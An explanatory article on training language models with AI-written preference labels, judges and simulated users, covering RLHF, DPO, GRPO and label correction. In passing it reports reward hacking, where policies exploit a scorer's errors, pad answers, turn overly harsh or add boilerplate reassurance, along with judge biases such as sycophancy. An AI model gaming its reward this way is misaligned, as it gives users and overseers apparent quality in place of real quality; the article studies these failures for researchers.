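# Training language models on automated preferences and simulated users: methods, feedback risks and transfer to new tasks

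## How models learn from preferences, and what "without human annotation" means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Researchers call this probability distribution a policy. RLHF changes the policy to make responses people like more probable and responses they dislike less probable. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and it is now one of several stages in training leading models.

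The human part of RLHF is slow and expensive. Since Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI in 2022, developers have handed more and more of it to other language models. A model may compare two answers, mark an answer against a rubric (a list of weighted written criteria), or act as a simulated user by writing the user's side of a conversation. Some methods need no second model because they compute the reward, the number that training tries to raise, from the confidence of the model being trained or from how often its answers agree with one another. Papers on these methods, including the one on CollabLLM (a 2025 method for training assistants on whole conversations), often describe the training as "without human annotation". This is often true of one stage of training but seldom of every stage, because people contribute to the ordinary pipeline at several points.

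### From prompts to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the version that became standard. The team, at OpenAI, started from GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. For about 33,000 prompts, the team then sampled four to nine responses each from its own models, and the contractors ranked them. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt with a label marking the better one, so a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a copy of the language model altered to output a single score for a response. In the last stage, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, the reward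 model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives two reasons for asking people to compare answers rather than write them: qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct wording, and comparing two drafts is much easier than writing an ideal one. Its example of a preference pair comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that positions change and the user should check a recent source. The label favours GPT-4 but does not record whether the correct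 name, the caveat or the greater length decided the choice.

Labels of this kind are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their trained contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. They also split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the labels from four. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors in the training groups. The drop is small, so the scores reflected more than individual contractors' quirks. However, the prompts came from customers, so even these human labels captured users' preferences only indirectly, and the team acknowledged that a contractor could misread what a customer wanted.

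To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the hidden score of a response. The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the training labels as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the other one.

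The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change any prediction, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The model also assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single scale of quality. If half the annotators prefer brief answers and half prefer long ones, the reward model still has to represent both preferences with one score per response.

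### The objective and its exact solution

With a reward model in hand, the obvious step would be to push the policy towards the highest score it can reach. This goes wrong because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling the responses it learned from. A policy that wanders far enough will find text that scores well and reads badly. Raising the measured reward without raising the quality it stands for is known as reward hacking. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving:

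$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $D$ for the collection of prompts, $\pi$ for the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy taken after supervised fine-tuning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. The second term is called the KL penalty, and $\beta$ controls how strongly it penalizes divergence.

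This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to new use:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To derive this policy, we write the divergence as an average logarithm and divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the task into minimising the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)$. The expression inside the second logarithm does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by $Z(x)$ makes it a probability distribution. The objective is then the divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot affect. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal,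 so the best policy is that distribution, as given above.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The best policy raises A's probability to only 0.29 with $\beta = 2$, but to 0.65 with $\beta = 0.5$ and nearly 1 with $\beta = 0.1$. Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a response with zero probability under that model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

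### PPO and GRPO

For a real language model nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since the sum runs over every possible response. Developers approach the solution by sampling responses, scoring them, adjusting the policy and starting again. Ouyang and colleagues did this with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO converts each reward into an advantage, the amount by which a response did better or worse than expected, and raises the probability of responses whose advantage is positive. The expectation comes from a value function, an additional copy of the model that predicts, at each token (a word or piece of a word), how much reward is still to come. PPO also limits the size of each step by maximising

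$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the probability of the sampled text under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy produced it. The clip function holds $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good response earns no further credit once the update has made it 20% more likely.

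Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, does away with the value function and the memory it takes up. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a judge (a language model prompted to compare or score answers) gives four responses rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5. The differences from the mean are 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3, and their squares average 0.065, so the standard deviation is about 0.255. Dividing the differences by it gives advantages of about 1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. The update reinforces every token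 of the response that scored 0.9 and suppresses the two that scored 0.4 and 0.2, with three times as much weight on the one that scored 0.2. The response that scored 0.5 affects the update only through the KL penalty, which GRPO normally keeps.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise when the scores come from a fallible judge. Scores of 0.54, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47 are ten times closer together than the earlier ones, yet they produce the same four advantages. If the small gaps are noise, the policy update is just as large but its direction is random. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the standard deviation. However, this weakens the signal from hard prompts on which only one or two attempts succeed, and those may be the prompts most worth learning from.

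### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model and no sampling. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so the term that nobody can compute drops out. What is left is a loss that ordinary training software can minimise:

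$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the average is over the preference pairs. The quantity $h(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable a response is under the policy than under the reference model. The two models are identical when training starts, so $h$ is zero for both responses and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training makes the preferred response three times as likely and the other a third as likely, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair falls to 0.59. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update.

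In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed as well as PPO or better and was far simpler to run. A known weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, which can widen while both become less likely. The lost probability then goes to text that appears in none of the pairs. Lambert suggests this may be one reason why methods that sample fresh responses can do better, but notes that its practical effect is poorly understood.

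### Online and offline training

The version of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues published trains offline, on a fixed set of responses and labels collected before training starts. PPO and GRPO train online, on responses that the current policy generates and that are scored during training. The distinction depends more on the data than on the algorithm, so developers can also run DPO online by sampling new pairs from the policy every few steps and having a judge label them. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places such methods midway between offline preference training and full reinforcement learning, and notes that they reveal ranking errors that a fixed set of comparisons would hide.

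The usual argument for online training is that in offline training the policy learns from text another model wrote, often the reference model, but in use it has to continue its own text. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) links this mismatch to a second problem: once the policy has moved far from the reference model, the penalty built into DPO-like methods no longer restrains it well. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO in several controlled comparisons, but that the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm. Evidence also suggests that the response pairs can come from models other than the policy. The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were both trained on pairs in which a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred response and one with 0.6 billion wrote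 the rejected response. The theory is that a policy learns more from a clear difference in quality than from wording like its own.

Online training can also do worse than offline training. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, used the same external reward model to score responses for offline and online versions of DPO. The offline run gained roughly 0.6 over its baseline by step 200 and held the gain, while the online run stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop. A reward model that labels a dataset once makes a fixed number of mistakes, but if it keeps scoring new responses during training, the policy can learn to exploit those mistakes repeatedly. This single comparison with one reward model does not overturn the results in favour of online training, but it suggests that the advantage of online training depends on how accurately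 the scorer judges unfamiliar text, which is a demanding condition when the scorer is itself a language model.

### Why developers want to do without annotators

The most obvious reason to replace human labels with model labels is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. A GRPO run over 31,000 prompts with four responses each needs 124,000 scores. If a score cost as much as a preference label, the run would cost at least $124,000 with human scoring and less than $1,240 with a model. However, Lambert's rule of thumb is that model labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased.

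The delay in human annotation is harder to fix with money. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data company as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with a small contract costing around $500,000. The early batches are used mainly to calibrate the instructions, and the buyer may discard much of them. Buyers need to book annotation work in mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Meanwhile, the model being trained keeps changing, so labels on last month's responses apply to an outdated version. Online training with human annotators would require them to label responses within the seconds or minutes between updates.

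Human preferences are harder to collect for conversations. Annotators normally compare only the final reply in an exchange. To judge earlier replies, they must keep talking to a live model, which the developer has to keep running. CollabLLM makes the reward for a reply depend on how the conversation goes afterwards, which requires many more conversations. For example, with 1,000 prompts, four candidate replies to each and three continuations of every reply, one pass through the data would take 12,000 multi-turn conversations. Each update then changes how the policy replies, so the old continuations no longer fit. Human annotators could not produce new conversations fast enough during a training run, but a simulated user can.

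### The human inputs that may remain

Ouyang and colleagues describe the 31,000 prompts in their reinforcement learning stage as a dataset "without any human labels". This is accurate in that no person scored the responses to those prompts, but the reward model that scored them was trained on rankings by hired contractors, and customers wrote the prompts. Even methods that hire no annotators can use five kinds of human input: prompts, written principles, reference answers, logs of real conversations, and the human preferences used to train the judge.

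Prompts determine which tasks the policy is trained on. OpenAI's contractors had to write the earliest prompts for InstructGPT because few people were yet sending instructions to GPT-3. Language models can now generate new prompts from a few seed examples, so people write a smaller share of them. Lambert still lists prompt writing as one of the main things developers pay people to do.

In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, called the constitution, and a language model picks whichever of two responses fits a principle better. The model can apply one page of principles to any number of comparisons, so the human work takes little time. That work still has a large effect, because changing one sentence can alter every label based on it.

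A judge can check a response against a reference answer, which in mathematics may be only the correct final number. For open questions in science, Lambert reproduces a prompt for having a language model write 7 to 20 weighted criteria based on the question and an ideal answer. The resulting rubric carries over whatever the ideal answer gets right or wrong. Either an expert or a stronger model may have written that answer, and the process involves more human work if an expert wrote it.

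Logs of real conversations supply opening messages, unfinished exchanges for the policy to continue, and examples of how users write, which a developer can use to build a simulated user. Some logs also contain judgements, because chat products ask users which of two answers is better or offer a thumbs-up button. Each click is a human annotation, even though the user wasn't hired as an annotator.

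The preference data used to train the judge is the hardest input to inspect. A judge is normally a finished commercial or open model that its developer has already trained on human comparisons, on labels from older models, or on both. The policy often starts from such a model too. According to Lambert, leading laboratories regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and no developer has yet released an open model with all of its human preference data and an account of how the data was collected. A team that prompts a commercial model as its judge may therefore pay no annotators but still train its policy towards the choices of another company's annotators, who followed instructions the team cannot read.

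## Preference labels written by a language model

The simplest way to replace human annotators in preference training is to show a language model the two responses an annotator would compare and ask it which is better. Its labels are then used as human labels would be, to train a reward model or in a DPO loss. When the labels train a reward model that is then used for reinforcement learning, researchers call the procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The best-known comparisons with human labels date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's, so their numbers are mostly of historical interest, but the methods for producing labels have stayed more relevant.

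### From a judge's answer to a label

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave their judge a prompt containing instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, the two candidate responses and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Summary=". The team, at Google, used the company's PaLM 2 models in sizes L, S and XS. For summaries of Reddit posts, the longer instructions defined coherence, accuracy and coverage before asking which summary was better, 1 or 2.

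The judge does not have to write its answer out. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a developer can read off the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ of the tokens "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one:

$$p = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}$$

With log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.5, the first response gets a soft label of 0.73, which reflects how close the decision was. A reward model trained on this label minimises $-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores. The minimum lies at $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a label of 0.73 trains the model towards a gap of one point. With a hard label of 1, the loss has no minimum at any finite gap, so training keeps widening it.

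The order in which a judge sees two responses affects its label. Lee and colleagues showed each pair twice, in both orders, and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. PaLM 2 L did so for 18% of pairs, S for 21% and XS for 56%. In those cases, L nearly always chose the first response, while the two smaller models nearly always chose the second. The usual remedy is to average the two scores. If response A gets 0.73 when it comes first and 0.45 when it comes second, its label is 0.59. Averaging removes the advantage of a position, but it can't produce a useful label if the judge responds only to position. For example, a judge that gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first produces a label of 0.5 for every pair.

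Developers can also have the judge explain which response is better before they read the two probabilities, appending the explanation to the prompt. With short instructions, this raised PaLM 2 L's agreement with human labels from 76.1% to 77.5% on summaries and from 67.8% to 69.1% on helpfulness. With detailed instructions, agreement rose by 0.6 points on summaries and 0.2 on helpfulness, and there was no gain on harmlessness. More elaborate prompts sometimes lowered agreement. On summaries, adding eight worked examples reduced it to 69.8%, and averaging over 16 sampled explanations reduced it to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how randomly the judge sampled.

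In Lee and colleagues' best result on summaries, the model judge agreed with human annotators 78% of the time. They compared this with an estimate that human annotators of the same dataset agree with one another 73–77% of the time. The comparison favors the judge because they tested it only on pairs for which the annotator had reported high confidence.

Swapping the order of the two responses doesn't correct a judge's bias towards long answers, because the longer response is longer in both positions. *ABC-Align* (2026), a paper on correcting AI labels, lists this bias among the reproducible errors of judges, along with position bias, sycophancy (siding with the user's opinion) and a preference for the judge's own text. People also tend to favour longer answers, so human evaluation may not reveal that a policy has learned to pad its responses.

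### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started this line of work with *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that was both helpful and harmless, and they replaced human labels with AI labels only for harmlessness. They began with a model that Anthropic had already trained with RLHF to be helpful, and that often complied with harmful requests.

In the first stage, this model corrected its own answers. The team gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them and a language model the rest. After the model answered, the team instructed it to criticise its answer based on one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and then to rewrite the answer accordingly. It did this four times per prompt. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model first recommended an app. In its critique, it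 called this an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and in its revision it advised the user against it. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions. To keep the new model useful, they also included the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models' revisions scored about as well without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques mainly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

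In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A judge, usually a pretrained model with no preference training, then produced a preference label by answering a multiple-choice question about them. Each question contained one of 16 principles, again drawn at random, such as choosing the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". This yielded 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The team mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a single reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning against it.

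AI labels made up 57% of the comparisons. People supplied every helpfulness label, including those used to train the starting model. They also supplied the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt and nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues accurately claimed only that they used no human labels identifying harmful outputs. Later descriptions of the method as training without human feedback leave out that the claim covered only harmfulness labels.

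Soft labels worked much better than hard ones in these experiments. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, the reasoning usually committed it to one option and pushed the probability close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses, so the team clamped every label to between 0.4 and 0.6. By the formula above, a label of 0.99 trains the reward model toward a gap of 4.6 points and a label of 0.6 toward a gap of only 0.4, so clamping keeps the judge's choice but removes most of the certainty attached to it. On a separate test of 438 comparisons, Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging over five sampled explanations, the technique that made Lee and colleagues' judge worse, so its value seems to depend on the model and the task.

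Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained only on human labels. Some of the difference may come from a change in instructions rather than from who wrote the labels. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier period in which annotators had often rewarded evasive replies, whereas raters in the final test had instructions to prefer replies that engaged with the request. Too much training led to reward hacking, in which the policy became overly harsh or added boilerplate to most of its replies assuring users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

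### Human and AI labels compared directly

Lee and colleagues ran the missing comparison between human labels and labels from a language model. Using existing datasets of response pairs for three tasks (summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue), they trained two reward models per task, one on the original human labels and one on labels from PaLM 2 L. They used each reward model to train a copy of PaLM 2 XS by reinforcement learning. Human raters then ranked the outputs, with three raters for each of about 2,000 sets of responses. The baseline was the same policy before reinforcement learning.

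| Human raters' win rates | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels over baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels over baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels over human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The length adjustment matters most for summaries. Baseline summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 161 for the policy trained on human labels and 164 for the one trained on AI labels. Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for equal lengths. Each policy's margin above a 50% win rate against the baseline shrank by more than half. The two policies still performed about equally, so length does not explain why AI labels worked about as well as human ones.

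For harmlessness, raters judged each response separately. They rated 88% of responses harmless from the model trained with AI labels, 76% from the model trained with human labels and 64% from the baseline. A plain refusal counts as harmless, so these percentages don't show how useful the responses were.

One team estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure covered two GPT-4 calls, one for each order of the responses, and the human figure left out the cost of training annotators. For 2026, Lambert estimates that a human label costs more than 100 times as much as an AI label.

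A reward model's accuracy on existing preference pairs is evidently a poor predictor of how it will behave once a policy optimises against it, which makes it harder to select a judge in advance. Lee and colleagues tested reward models on held-out human preferences for summaries. The model trained on AI labels was right 74.2% of the time and the one trained on human labels 79.3%, yet the resulting policies were equally good. They also compared two judge prompts. The short prompt produced a reward model with 77.9% accuracy and the detailed prompt, with reasoning, produced one with 74.2%, but raters preferred the summaries from the detailed prompt's policy 59% of the time.

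The team also tried doing without the reward model. In this variant, direct RLAIF, the judge scores every response during reinforcement learning on a scale from 1 to 10. The score is an average weighted by the judge's own token probabilities:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

Direct RLAIF rewards each response with the judge's average score, weighted by the probability the judge gives each score. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 6, 7 and 8, the response receives 7.1, which is then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The method was motivated by the fact that a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on, whereas a general-purpose judge was never fitted to those responses. When both methods used PaLM 2 XS as the judge, raters preferred summaries from direct RLAIF to those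 from ordinary RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. For helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model as the starting policy, and the trained policy still beat the starting policy in 66% of comparisons.

Later work extended the use of AI judges and questioned some of the gains. Lambert describes how developers moved from AI preference labels to AI evaluation and then to rubric scores used as rewards. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* examined popular open models that had first imitated a teacher model's answers and then trained on a critic model's preferences. It attributed almost all of the second step's improvement to the common practice of using a weaker model as teacher than as critic. When the teacher was strong, the second step added little. A gain over a baseline may therefore reflect a weak baseline, though this does not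 directly affect Lee and colleagues' finding that human and AI labels worked equally well, since both of their policies started from the same baseline.

### Labelling fresh responses during training

Direct RLAIF used the judge during training but still needed reinforcement learning. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also used the judge during training, but with DPO instead. At each training step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a judge reads them in both orders and picks one, and a DPO update follows. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the loss as that of ordinary DPO, except that the current policy supplies the pairs. Updating the policy also changes which responses it writes and which one the judge prefers, but the method treats each labelled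 pair as fixed data during an update.

On Reddit summaries, ordinary offline DPO improved at first but deteriorated sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online version kept improving. Guo and colleagues had human raters compare the best version of each. The online policy won 64% of comparisons on summaries and lost 8%, with the rest tied. It won 59% and lost 20% on helpfulness, and won 60% and lost 4% on harmlessness. Online training also did better than offline training with two other preference losses, IPO and SLiC.

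In these comparisons, the offline policy learned from human labels on old responses and the online policy from PaLM 2 L's labels on new ones, so both the labeller and the responses differed. An experiment with smaller judges helps to separate the two effects. According to an automatic evaluator, Gemini Pro, online DPO beat the offline version 82% of the time with PaLM 2 L as judge, 47% with PaLM 2 S and 36% with PaLM 2 XS. Fresh responses alone therefore did not make up for a weak judge. A second test kept the online procedure but replaced the live judge with the reward model from the RLAIF run. The policy trained with the reward model won less than 30% of comparisons against the policy trained with the live judge, which supports the idea that reward models grow stale.

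Models trained with online DPO also wrote longer answers. When Guo and colleagues grouped responses by length, raters still scored the online policy higher within each group. Changing the judge's prompt to favour "helpful and very short" responses cut the average answer on the helpfulness task from about 120 tokens to about 40, but human quality scores fell from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, barely above the untrained baseline's 3.19. This implies that an unintended bias in the judge can pass into the policy just as easily.

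Guo and colleagues tested on prompts from the same datasets they trained on, and their main experiments used only the smallest PaLM 2 as the policy. Later work has mostly changed the kind of feedback the judge provides. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) replaces the choice between two responses with a numerical reward for each, which preserves how much better one response is. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) addresses judges that are too expensive to run on every response. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write plans for alignment research and scored its own plans during training. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 wrote detailed feedback on a limited number of those plans to improve the scoring. Training on Opus's own scores throughout, which would normally cost too much, served as an upper limit for comparison. Scoring responses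 during training can also give worse results than using a fixed set of labels, as the *CroCo* experiment in the previous section showed.

### Training a judge on deliberately worse answers

All of these methods depend on the judge, and the usual way to improve a judge is to train it on human preferences. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make pairs of answers whose correct label is known in advance. A language model answers an instruction, then writes a closely related instruction that asks for something different and answers that too. The second answer is fluent and competent, but it is a poor answer to the original instruction, so the first should be preferred.

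Wang and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge pairs of responses, using 20,582 reasoning questions that people had typed into a public chatbot. For each pair, the judge wrote up to 15 chains of reasoning, each ending in a verdict. The team randomly chose one chain with the correct verdict for fine-tuning and dropped the pair if no chain was correct. The improved judge then generated the chains for the next round, but each round of fine-tuning started from the original model.

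On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences, accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same model trained on about 10,000 human-labelled examples reached 85.6%. The gains were largest on difficult chat comparisons (58.9% to 84.2%) and safety (69.2% to 91.5%). Accuracy on reasoning rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, and accuracy on easy chat fell slightly. Agreement with human raters on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

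The difference between the benchmarks is consistent with how the pairs are made. Training on them teaches a judge to notice when a good-looking answer misses what the user asked for. The pairs contain no information about which of two adequate answers people would prefer, and many real comparisons are between two adequate answers. The method also built on existing work, since people wrote the instructions and Meta had already tuned the judge to follow instructions before the first round.

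### When the judge is systematically wrong

Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical objection to AI labels is that RLAIF replaces $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers the first response, with $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. More labels will average out differences that vary randomly from pair to pair, but if the two probabilities differ in a consistent direction, a larger dataset only makes the reward model fit the wrong probability more closely.

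Optimisation then enlarges the error. Suppose people are indifferent between a short and a long version of the same answer, but the judge chooses the long version 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score the long version higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. Under the exact solution in the previous section, the best policy multiplies the odds of the long version by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, or about 58 when $\beta = 0.1$. If both versions were equally likely before training, the long one appears 98% of the time afterwards.

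People also differ in their preferences, so a judge has no single standard to match. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators and had language models predict each person's choices. Giving the model examples of that person's earlier choices raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over a judge without them, and the gains were largest when the examples included the person's explanations. An ordinary judge approximates a consensus, and the people furthest from the consensus were harder to simulate. Correcting a judge to match human labels therefore requires deciding whose labels to use.

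### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Adding a small number of human labels to a large set of AI labels does not solve the problem of AI labels favouring longer text. If 1,000 human labels favour the long version half the time and 19,000 AI labels favour it 60% of the time, the pooled rate is 59.5%. Lee and colleagues trained a summarisation reward model on both kinds of label together and found no improvement over human labels alone. The policy beat the baseline 71% of the time with both kinds and 74% with human labels alone, a difference within the margin of error. The AI labels were unlikely to help in this test because the dataset already had a human label for every pair.

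A better approach is to use the human labels to measure the judge's error. One version is prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. Suppose a judge favours the longer answer in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, which people have also labelled, the judge favours the longer answer 61% of the time and people favour it 50% of the time. Subtracting the judge's bias of about 11 points gives a corrected estimate of 49% for the large set, whose size makes the estimate more precise.

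Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this correction to DPO. With $N$ pairs labelled only by the judge and $n$ pairs labelled by both the judge and people, their loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\hat z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\hat z_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\big]$$

where $\hat z$ is the judge's label, $z$ the human label, $\ell$ the DPO loss on a pair and $w_i$ a weight explained below. The first sum is ordinary DPO on AI labels. The second estimates how far the AI labels distort that loss, and the method subtracts it.

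The margin $m = \beta[h(y_1) - h(y_2)]$ measures how far the policy has moved towards the first response. When the judge and annotator agree, the bracket in the correction is zero. When the judge picks the first response and the annotator the second, the bracket is $-\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m) = -m$. Subtracting it adds $w_i m/n$ to the loss, and training can lower that term only by shifting probability towards the annotator's choice. Only disagreements contribute, so a judge that is usually right needs few corrections. However, the term itself does not limit how far the margin can move, so a flexible policy could overfit the small human sample.

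The weight is necessary because the human-labelled responses may come from a different model. Xia and colleagues allow for outside datasets such as OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, and set

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(y_1 \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{hum}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ and $\pi_{\text{hum}}$ are the policies that wrote the AI-labelled and human-labelled responses. Pairs that are typical of the AI-labelled data count for more. Such ratios are hard to keep stable for long texts, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. If every token in a 200-token response is 2% more likely under one policy than the other, the ratio for that response is already about 52, and for a pair of them about 2,750. A handful of pairs can then determine the whole correction.

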